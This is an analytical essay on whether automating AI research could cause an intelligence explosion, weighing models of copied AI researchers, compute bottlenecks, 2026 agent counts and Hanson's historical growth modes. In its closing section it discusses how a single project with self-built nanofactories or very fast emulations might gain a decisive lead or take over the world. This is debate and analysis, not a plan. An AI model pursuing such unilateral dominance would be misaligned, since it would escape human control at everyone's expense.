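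This growth involves no recursive self-improvement. Computer prices fall at the same rate however many machine workers there are, so the machines do not speed up research. Growth rises tenfold because the labour force no longer depends on births to grow, and because production depends much more on computers, which improve faster than other technology. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4 per cent a year even with machine workers, no faster than before. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, reducing the weight of human labour in production from 25 to 24 per cent was enough to replace steady growth with growth that keeps accelerating. He preferred the first version because he wanted conservative estimates.

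In 2008 Hanson considered brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. In his book with Yudkowsky, he expects people to build as many emulations as they need and the whole world economy to speed up as a result. Yudkowsky was less impressed by copying. He saw emulations as "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and the scenario as more of the same at a higher speed. He added that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times as efficient would also know how to improve the emulations' minds. Someone can therefore accept that researchers can be copied and still take either side of the debate.

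Carl Shulman, in a guest post, argued that copying could start an intelligence explosion inside the project that first made it cheap. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the supply of experts no longer limits the project, and the supply of hardware does. Shulman wrote s for the project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, h for its hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

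ds/dt = h · e(s)

If a few thousand people were still making progress when the project reached this point, a government could give it the country's server farms to run millions of copies. Each gain in efficiency would then add far more researchers than before.

The equation supports a sudden jump in speed better than it supports an explosion. Multiplying h by ten makes everything happen in a tenth of the time but doesn't change whether successive doublings of efficiency get longer or shorter. If each doubling took longer than the last with a thousand emulations, it would still do so with ten thousand. Whether the doublings get shorter depends on how e rises with s, and so again on the returns to research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar result from a different model, in which more computing power or research effort speeds up progress without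 changing whether gains amplify themselves.

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers copying in isolation. He imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant adult copies of people at some cost. He argues that the machine would restore the loop between population and ideas that Kremer described, because copies need no childhood.

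In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, making a copy of a person takes 10 units, and the ideas of 100 people raise productivity by 5 per cent a year. If the flow of ideas keeps pace with the population, the population takes nine years to triple, but between years 16 and 19 it grows from about 1,700 to about 49,000. The numbers eventually become too large for his spreadsheet, whereas a version with steady population growth runs for about a thousand years without that problem. In this example, new ideas never get harder to find. Karnofsky notes that technological progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

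### Counting the copies

The number of copies a developer can run is the computing power it has for running models divided by the amount each copy uses. An outsider can estimate this number from prices. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. Suppose an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, at $10 per million tokens. It writes about 4.3 million tokens a day, which costs about $43. For $1 billion a year, a developer could keep about 63,000 such agents running.

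The inputs are assumed round numbers, and any of them could be several times too high or too low. Agents usually read much more than they write, which adds to the cost, but a developer pays less to use its own model than its customers do. Agents are also not equivalent to employees. An agent that never stops works more than four times as many hours a year as a person, so even if half its work were useless, it would do as many useful hours of work as two people, though its judgement may not be as good as theirs.

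The growth of this workforce matters more than its present size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, AI would contribute about 25 times as much as people by the end of it, and total research effort would have risen 13-fold. The paper concludes that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

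However, the tenfold fall in cost applies to a fixed level of ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost $0.04. Developers mostly want the newest models for research, so the number of copies they use should grow more slowly, although each copy is more capable.

Much of the growth also comes from spending on hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse support their tenfold figure with a trend in which training runs become 4.5 times as large each year and training methods improve threefold. If the amount of hardware for training and running models stopped growing, only the threefold improvement would remain, or ninefold with their informal allowance for techniques applied after the main training. That is still much faster than human research effort grows. But self-sustaining acceleration has to come from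 these improvements in methods, because the rest of the growth depends on people continuing to buy more computers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth in Jones's model, because they increase the number of AI researchers. Gains in capability raise the limit on what research can achieve but don't add researchers. A fixed number of AI researchers, like a fixed number of human ones, cannot sustain exponential growth, so making a million copies once would boost growth only temporarily.

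### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand times the progress

In Jones's research equation, the exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32 per cent. A thousand times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 250 times as fast. The value of 0.4 is illustrative, since nobody knows the right value for copies of an AI.

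The estimates of r in the previous section already include the effect of duplicated effort, because they are based on past progress by human researchers, who also repeat one another's work. Duplication would change the conclusion only if copies duplicated more work than people do, or if duplication got worse as the number of copies grew far beyond any human workforce.

The economist Phil Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, thinks the second is likely. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the usual models allow progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. He gives the example of trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them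 and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools for dividing up work and combining the results raise the ceiling, and the speed of progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools. Suppose a laboratory already has as many researchers as it can use. It then copies them until it has a thousand times as many, but its tools raise the ceiling only tenfold. With λ at 0.4, research becomes 2.5 times as fast instead of 16 times.

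If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual predictions still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may speed up growth without making it keep accelerating. So an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 still rules one out.

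This helps the gradualists, because most of the estimates for software were above 1. But Trammell has no measurement of how fast the ceiling rises, and he still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has, so past growth is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way.

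Some steps also have to wait for others, however large the workforce is. A laboratory with more computers can run more experiments at once, but it can't analyse a result before the experiment finishes. In Burtsev's model, a gain in research ability leads to a further gain after one development cycle. Suppose the further gain is 1.5 times as large as the first, after allowing for research getting harder, and a cycle takes six months. The extra ability can then grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, no matter how much research the laboratory does in between.

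Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If ten copies share the blind spot that causes the mistake, the chance remains 30 per cent. Real copies fall in between, because developers can give them different instructions and their answers vary at random. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems trained mostly on human work cannot go beyond existing human concepts. If so, more copies would not help.

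### What copies can do that a larger staff cannot

A developer can use computing power to make AI researchers faster as well as more numerous. Suppose it has enough for 1,000 researchers at human speed, or for 100 that think ten times as fast. With λ at 0.4, the first group makes progress about 16 times as fast as a single human-speed researcher. The second makes progress about 63 times as fast, because its members duplicate less work and each completes ten times as many steps in a day. The figure of 63 is an upper limit, since it assumes that making researchers ten times as fast takes no more computing power than running ten times as many, and that none of them has to wait for an experiment. Still, a λ estimated for larger teams of people doesn't account for the gains from making researchers faster.

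Copies can also share what they know more easily than people can. Yudkowsky doubted that, after the invention of farming, a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He gave more credit to writing and to specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs, without years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large but one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He also thinks developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

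In a second guest post, Shulman pointed out that the owner of an emulation could pay to train it once and then copy the trained version. In his example, millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, specialise in one language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, take over. A company with human programmers would have to retrain or replace them one by one. Competition would also favour whichever emulation was best at a job, even by a small margin, and its owner could fill every post with copies of it.

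An AI developer could run copies of its best automated researcher on every available computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. But copying the best researcher is a single improvement. Once the whole staff consists of its copies, the developer has to train or design a better researcher to improve the staff further.

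Shulman also expected copies to cooperate unusually well, because they would start with the same aims. Hanson disagreed, pointing out that even twins fight.

### Agents at work in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were working at a time on its main internal platform. That is close to the size of the workforce in the price example, but it is a count of running agents, not researchers. Some may be fixing a small error in a program or waiting for a test to finish, and people still choose much of the work. The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic essay, reports that human review of code had become a new bottleneck at the company. Adding agents does little to relieve such a bottleneck until they can also review code.

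Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, and it may still be small. The growth shows how quickly a company can expand this kind of workforce when it already has the computers, since it has no one to recruit. It doesn't show that research became a hundred times as fast. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers often had several coding agents working at once and were running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as such figures.

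Each agent a company uses for research also takes computing power that the company could have sold to customers. Hanson made this point in 2008 in reply to Shulman and Yudkowsky, who argued that the first project with cheap emulations could pull ahead by using its own emulated engineers at cost. He said the true cost of keeping an emulation was whatever someone else would have paid to rent it. He added that if supplying oneself at cost were such an advantage, companies would combine into huge groups to do it, but most such groups work better when broken up. Earlier in the exchange, Shulman had argued that a project that alone knew how to make cheap emulations would get far more from each dollar of research than its rivals could.

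Both points apply to AI companies in 2026. A developer that uses a model before releasing it has workers that its rivals can't rent, which is the advantage Shulman had in mind. But the developer gives up revenue by keeping those workers for its own research. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the computing power to supply them. The faster demand outgrows supply, the more revenue a company gives up for each agent it keeps.

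## Computing power and experiments as limits

A developer that used all its computers to run AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas. Most ideas for improving a language model need a trial training run, which takes chips, electricity and time however clever the people or programs that planned it. Self-improvement can multiply the thinking that goes into research without multiplying these other inputs. If research can't do without them, economists have a good reason to expect AI progress at ordinary speeds, even if many good ideas remain to be found.

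In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production as a list of tasks that machines gradually take over. When every task is essential, the ones that improve most slowly limit overall growth. Farming, for example, became much more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and growth came to depend on services that improve slowly. Similarly, the tasks that AI can't do could come to take up nearly all the time and money spent on research.

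### How well thinking can replace experiments

How tightly one input holds back the others depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If a laboratory that wants the same research at the lowest cost then uses 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5. When σ is constant, research effort R follows the formula

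R = [s · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking by people or AI, and s is the weight of computing power. When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = K^s · L^(1−s).

Suppose K and L have equal weight and both start at 1, and then only L grows. With σ at 0.5, R equals 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which never exceeds 2 however large L gets. This is Amdahl's law again, for a project in which half the work can't be sped up. The table shows the research speedup for other values of σ, assuming progress is proportional to R.

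| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of software progress, but the ceiling may be very high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post by Davidson, considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit a decade of progress into four months. People who agree that computing power is a bottleneck can therefore still expect very different futures.

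In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what σ implies for a feedback loop running on a fixed amount of computing power. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Ideas still get harder to find, so progress slows, as it does with a fixed human staff. The only exception is if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (β below 0), in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

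If σ is exactly 1, the loop can still sustain its own acceleration, but extra thinking counts only in proportion to its weight. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the returns to research, r, would have to exceed 3 for the acceleration to continue. If σ is above 1, the threshold for r is 1, as in the simpler models.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could see how far each company shifted from staff to computers. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power.

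They got the opposite result when they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Yet the companies spent a falling share of their money on staff, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with more thinking. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

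The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026.

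Later spending estimates also raise doubts about the ratio of a third. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of documents shown to investors before the year ended. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share for the final training runs of released models at 9.6 per cent. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generated training data and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. All three companies spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

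These figures show that laboratories value experiments highly, but they don't establish that thinking can't replace them. A company would also buy a lot of computing power if that were cheaper than hiring more staff.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make a correction that cuts estimates of r to about a third, taking σ = 1 as the baseline. They give computing power a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold. They put the yearly gain in training efficiency at threefold, which implies an r of about 0.96. If computing power stopped growing, only thinking, with its one-third weight, would remain in the feedback loop, and the effective r would fall to about 0.32.

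Nobody has measured σ reliably, so Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test it directly. They propose giving teams random computing budgets and checking how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, computing power may be less of a bottleneck. But a test at the largest scale requires one of the largest training runs, which very few organisations can afford. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

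### Improvements that work only at large scale

The amount of computing power available also affects which discoveries are useful. A 2024 study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Even after they added estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, the total at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

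Much of the missing gain seems to depend on the scale of training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives early transformers an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

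The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the 3,360-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. If the figure is roughly right, however, larger computers produced part of the apparent gain in efficiency directly, as well as by allowing more experiments. If a company trained ever larger transformers without changing their design, its models would seem to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year compared with an LSTM.

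Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips. In their example, capability equals training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithm, but efficiency above the amount of training computing has no effect. With 100 units of computing, better algorithms raise capability until their efficiency reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. Even a further thousandfold gain in efficiency would add nothing.

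They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger computers. With fixed chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Eth and Davidson raise the opposite possibility, that each increase in computing power made new easy discoveries available. Without those increases, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than it has in the past.

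### Data

Training data may be another input that thinking can't fully replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge claims that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of this progress, such as filtering out poor text, seems to bring only a one-time gain. Other kinds of data could grow with the number of AI researchers. For example, a model can write programming exercises and check the solutions by running them. But it can't find out how patients respond to a new drug unless someone gives it to them.

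A shortage of data would therefore slow progress on some abilities much more than others. The abilities needed for AI research may be among the less affected, because much of that work is programming. In the 2024 study of algorithmic efficiency, most improvements seemed to help models learn more from the same data, which is a reason to doubt that data will become a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence is weak either way, because existing studies compare published models that differ in both their algorithms and their data. They propose experiments that vary the two separately.

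### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment. With plenty of thinking available, a laboratory could check experiments for mistakes before running them, choose only the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the result was clear. In the example with σ at 0.5, making every experiment ten times as informative would be like having ten times the computing power, and would raise the ceiling from twice the original speed to 20 times.

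Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Relying too much on small experiments is risky, because the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a valuable invention may look unimpressive at small scale. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with small models by comparing the two designs at several sizes.

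However, a laboratory that learns to use experiments a thousandth of the usual size gets a one-time thousandfold increase in the number it can run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. Suppose a laboratory can run 10 large experiments a month, and training then becomes twice as efficient. The laboratory can run 20 if it can test new ideas on models as capable as the old ones. If it has to test them on models as capable as its new best model, each experiment needs as much computing power as before, and it can still run only 10. The loop can therefore relieve its own shortage of experiments only if tests on less capable models remain useful.

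Davidson notes that laboratories gained computing power but couldn't run more experiments at nearly the largest scale, because the largest training runs grew too. Software still kept improving. If σ were near zero, the growing research staffs should have added almost nothing, so the evidence fits better with a σ that is low but not zero, or with a large role for smaller experiments. To account for a fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the outcome uncertain.

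The time a training run takes is a less serious obstacle. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can make each run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for building a more capable model. A two-month run would then take about 20 days. As long as runs keep getting shorter, waiting for them delays an acceleration but doesn't prevent it. If experiments are scarce and σ is below 1, however, research can still speed up a great deal at first, but the loop can't sustain its own acceleration near the ceiling. A lack of outside data, or of training runs large enough for new algorithms to work, could stop the acceleration in the same way.

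Companies keep buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A laboratory limited by its computing power could still speed up its research by buying more chips, but its progress would then depend on chip factories, power supplies and funding. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and judged that a faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes.

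## Growth modes: a fast transition shared by the whole economy

A laboratory that buys its chips, electricity and funding from outside can't keep accelerating for long unless its suppliers speed up too. Hanson expected the next great acceleration to happen across the whole economy, with suppliers speeding up as well. In his book with Yudkowsky, he lists their points of agreement, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

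### Three growth rates in two million years

Hanson based his expectation of fast growth on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he divided the past two million years into three long periods, called growth modes, in each of which world output doubled at a roughly steady rate. In his account, some industries are growing much faster than the overall economy at any time, but nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else begins to grow as fast as it does.

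Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economist Bradford De Long. Nobody recorded output in ancient times, so De Long estimated it from population, assuming a simple link between population growth and income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, based partly on genetics, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

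Hanson first tried adding up several exponential curves, one for each mode. This took four curves, and he could find no clear meaning for one of them. He preferred a formula that lets the change between two modes be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and both grow exponentially. If a is 1, the formula adds them. If a is large, output follows whichever is larger, so growth jumps to the new rate when y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, growth speeds up gradually. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

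The table gives his results, along with the growth of the largest animal brains, which he included as a possible earlier mode. The speed ratios follow from the doubling times.

| What grew | Doubling time | When this mode became the largest | Speed compared with the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.9 |
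| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because world output was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His formula treats the economy at that time as in the middle of a very gradual change, with growth still rising towards its final rate.

### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

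The forecast comes from dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the speedup in an earlier transition. If the next mode is 140 times as fast as industry, matching the speedup from farming to industry, output will double every 2.3 weeks. If it is 250 times as fast, matching the speedup from hunting to farming, output will double every 1.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and become 67 million times as large. Hanson thought such growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

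His 2008 popular account in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, is the source of his forecast that the economy might double every week to month. The article's numbers give a longer range. He starts from a doubling time of 15 years and expects growth to become 60 to 250 times as fast, which gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper much better.

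The choice of formula matters even more. A plain sum of four curves fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7, but extrapolating from it gives four possible doubling times, ranging from under three weeks to four years. In a message of June 1998 announcing *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had forecast a doubling time between one month and four years.

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to pre-1900 data. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

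Growth since 2000 gives a reason to doubt the starting point of Hanson's two-week forecast. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's 2020 essay for Coefficient Giving, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. With a steady doubling time of 15 years, it would have grown 2.4-fold. Hanson's preferred formula implies about 2.7-fold, because growth should have been speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. There was no such speed-up. Starting instead from the 19 years that the last doubling took, the same ratios give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks. That would still be very fast, so the forecast depends much more on whether another jump will happen than on the exact starting point.

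Hanson's estimate of when the next growth mode will begin is even weaker. World output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so by that pattern the next mode was already overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode should arrive around 2075.

### The emulation economy

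Hanson looked for an innovation that could cause such a jump and ruled out anything that improves only one sector. Manufacturing made up less than 10 per cent of the American economy, so even a perfect way to make goods would not be enough. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything.

The obvious objection is that machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson answered by picturing a landscape in which the height of each task shows how much better people are at it than machines. As machines improve, the sea rises and covers the lowest tasks, while the tasks still on dry land often become more valuable. Car factories, for example, put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of car designers. But if the sea reached a wide plateau, the same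 steady rise would cover a huge number of jobs almost at once.

He expected a plateau because he thought the first machines with human abilities would be brain emulations, and an emulated person should be about as good as the original at most tasks. Companies could then copy workers, as in his 1998 model, so output would grow much faster even without recursive self-improvement.

In the chapter "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how competition to emulate the brain might develop. If a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost a trillion dollars, no investors would pay for it. Once the price fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Hanson doubted that the first group to succeed would be much more than a year ahead, because there are probably few ways to emulate a brain. That group would then have to make its emulations cheaper, mostly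 through many small improvements, and sell them once they cost less than the workers in some profession. Regulators would need to approve them, and customers would need months or years to reorganise around them. The winners might earn trillions of dollars, and the leading country might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world.

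Language models began doing office work before anyone had emulated a human brain. Much of Hanson's argument applies to any machine that can do most jobs, but the plateau may not. Language models are far better at some tasks than at others, so they could take over jobs a few at a time, and the effects could be gradual, as they were with earlier automation.

### Steps or a single curve

Hanson extrapolates from very few cases, since three economic modes provide only two jumps. Brain growth adds a third, but Hanson admits it isn't directly comparable with economic output. Two or three jumps are too few to show how much the next one might differ.

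The ancient data are also poor. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) reports that most authorities roughly agree about early populations, but that one estimate for around 5000 BC is eight times the others. Hanson's formula places the change to farming at almost exactly that date. An eightfold difference is three doublings, or about 2,700 years of growth at the farming rate. The steady growth rate for hunting depends mostly on the two early population figures that Hanson added.

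Roodman interprets the same history as one long acceleration, with farming and industry as stages of it rather than separate modes. In his account, the larger the world economy became, the faster it doubled on average. A simple model of this makes the percentage growth rate proportional to Y^B, where Y is output. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in the simplest version of Kremer's population model, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent. Growth could then speed up again without a new mode if the old feedback between output and ideas returned.

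Hanson had compared his modes with a curve of this type. The best-fitting curve had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson's comparison somewhat unfairly favours his modes, because his formula has more adjustable parameters. But the twentieth century is a problem for the single curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell substantially behind the accelerating trend, and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years.

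Ben Garfinkel doubted both readings in his 2020 post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He considered most data from before modern times very unreliable, and thought a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explained the record at least as well as continuous acceleration. If so, there was only one jump, and there is no pattern to extend. A commenter on the post replied that some of his tests are evidence only against acceleration at a particular speed (B = 1), and that a smaller B could still be right.

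Archaeology doesn't settle the matter either. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson welcomed evidence that farming villages in the Near East had roots going back 20,000 years, because he now expected the change to farming to have been as smooth as the change to industry. But his earlier paper had found the change to farming much sharper, so if evidence of a gradual change supports the newer version of his model, it also counts against the earlier fit.

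Even on the most sceptical of these readings, growth became many times faster at least once. So it is hard to dismiss another acceleration merely because growth has been steady for a few decades, but we can infer little from this about how fast the next one would be.

### What the calendar leaves out

Yudkowsky objected to extending the curve at all. He thought the trend, like Moore's law, might not survive a change in what produced it, and in all three economic modes the output came from people whose brains ran at human speed. He noted that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in the underlying causes. He also complained that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion.

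Hanson answered that everyone has to understand new things by comparing them with old ones, and he again preferred the comparisons that growth economists make. But he thought there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky's objection undermines the precise forecast more than the expectation of fast growth, because he thought faster researchers would speed up progress. Hanson's historical curve also differs from his own model of what causes growth. Extrapolating the curve gives a doubling time for output of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while his 1998 model, which starts from the falling cost of machine workers, gives 18 months, or about 78 weeks. He thought other versions of the model might give much faster growth, but a gap of at least thirtyfold means that his mechanism does not by itself explain his extrapolation.

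### How far one project could get ahead

Hanson expected the gains to spread because firms depend on each other. If a company succeeds with parts bought from others, its suppliers gain too. Competitors find out what it is doing and copy it, especially if they use the same standards. He also thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up in a large community of makers and users that a secret project would lack.

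History includes transitions of both kinds. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, but the leaders in farming and industry had much smaller advantages. Hanson explained the difference by how easily information leaks. Chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, but people could copy their neighbours' farms and factories. AI developers resemble those neighbours, since they hire from the same pool of researchers, use much of the same software and read one another's published work.

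Yudkowsky agreed that dependence on others had kept the computer industry from producing a runaway leader, as it had held back Engelbart's team. He thought a project could escape this limit by taking over its own supply chain. His example was a nanofactory, an imagined machine that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself and its power supply. He guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because it would not come with chip factories, but that someone given a nanofactory and a library of designs might be able to.

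Yudkowsky then added emulated researchers who run 10,000 times as fast as people. An hour's lead would give them more than a year of thinking time, which they could use to become faster still. He used the story to argue that races become less stable as competitors need less from outside, though he did not expect the story itself to happen.

Hanson's next post was titled "Dreams of Autarky", autarky being the attempt to live without trade. Self-sufficiency lowers output, but how much that matters depends on how fast output grows. Suppose a project that makes everything itself produces only a hundredth as much as it would with trade. If its output doubles every month while the rest of the world hardly grows, it makes up the difference in less than seven months. If its output doubles once a year, it needs almost seven years, which gives others plenty of time to learn its methods.

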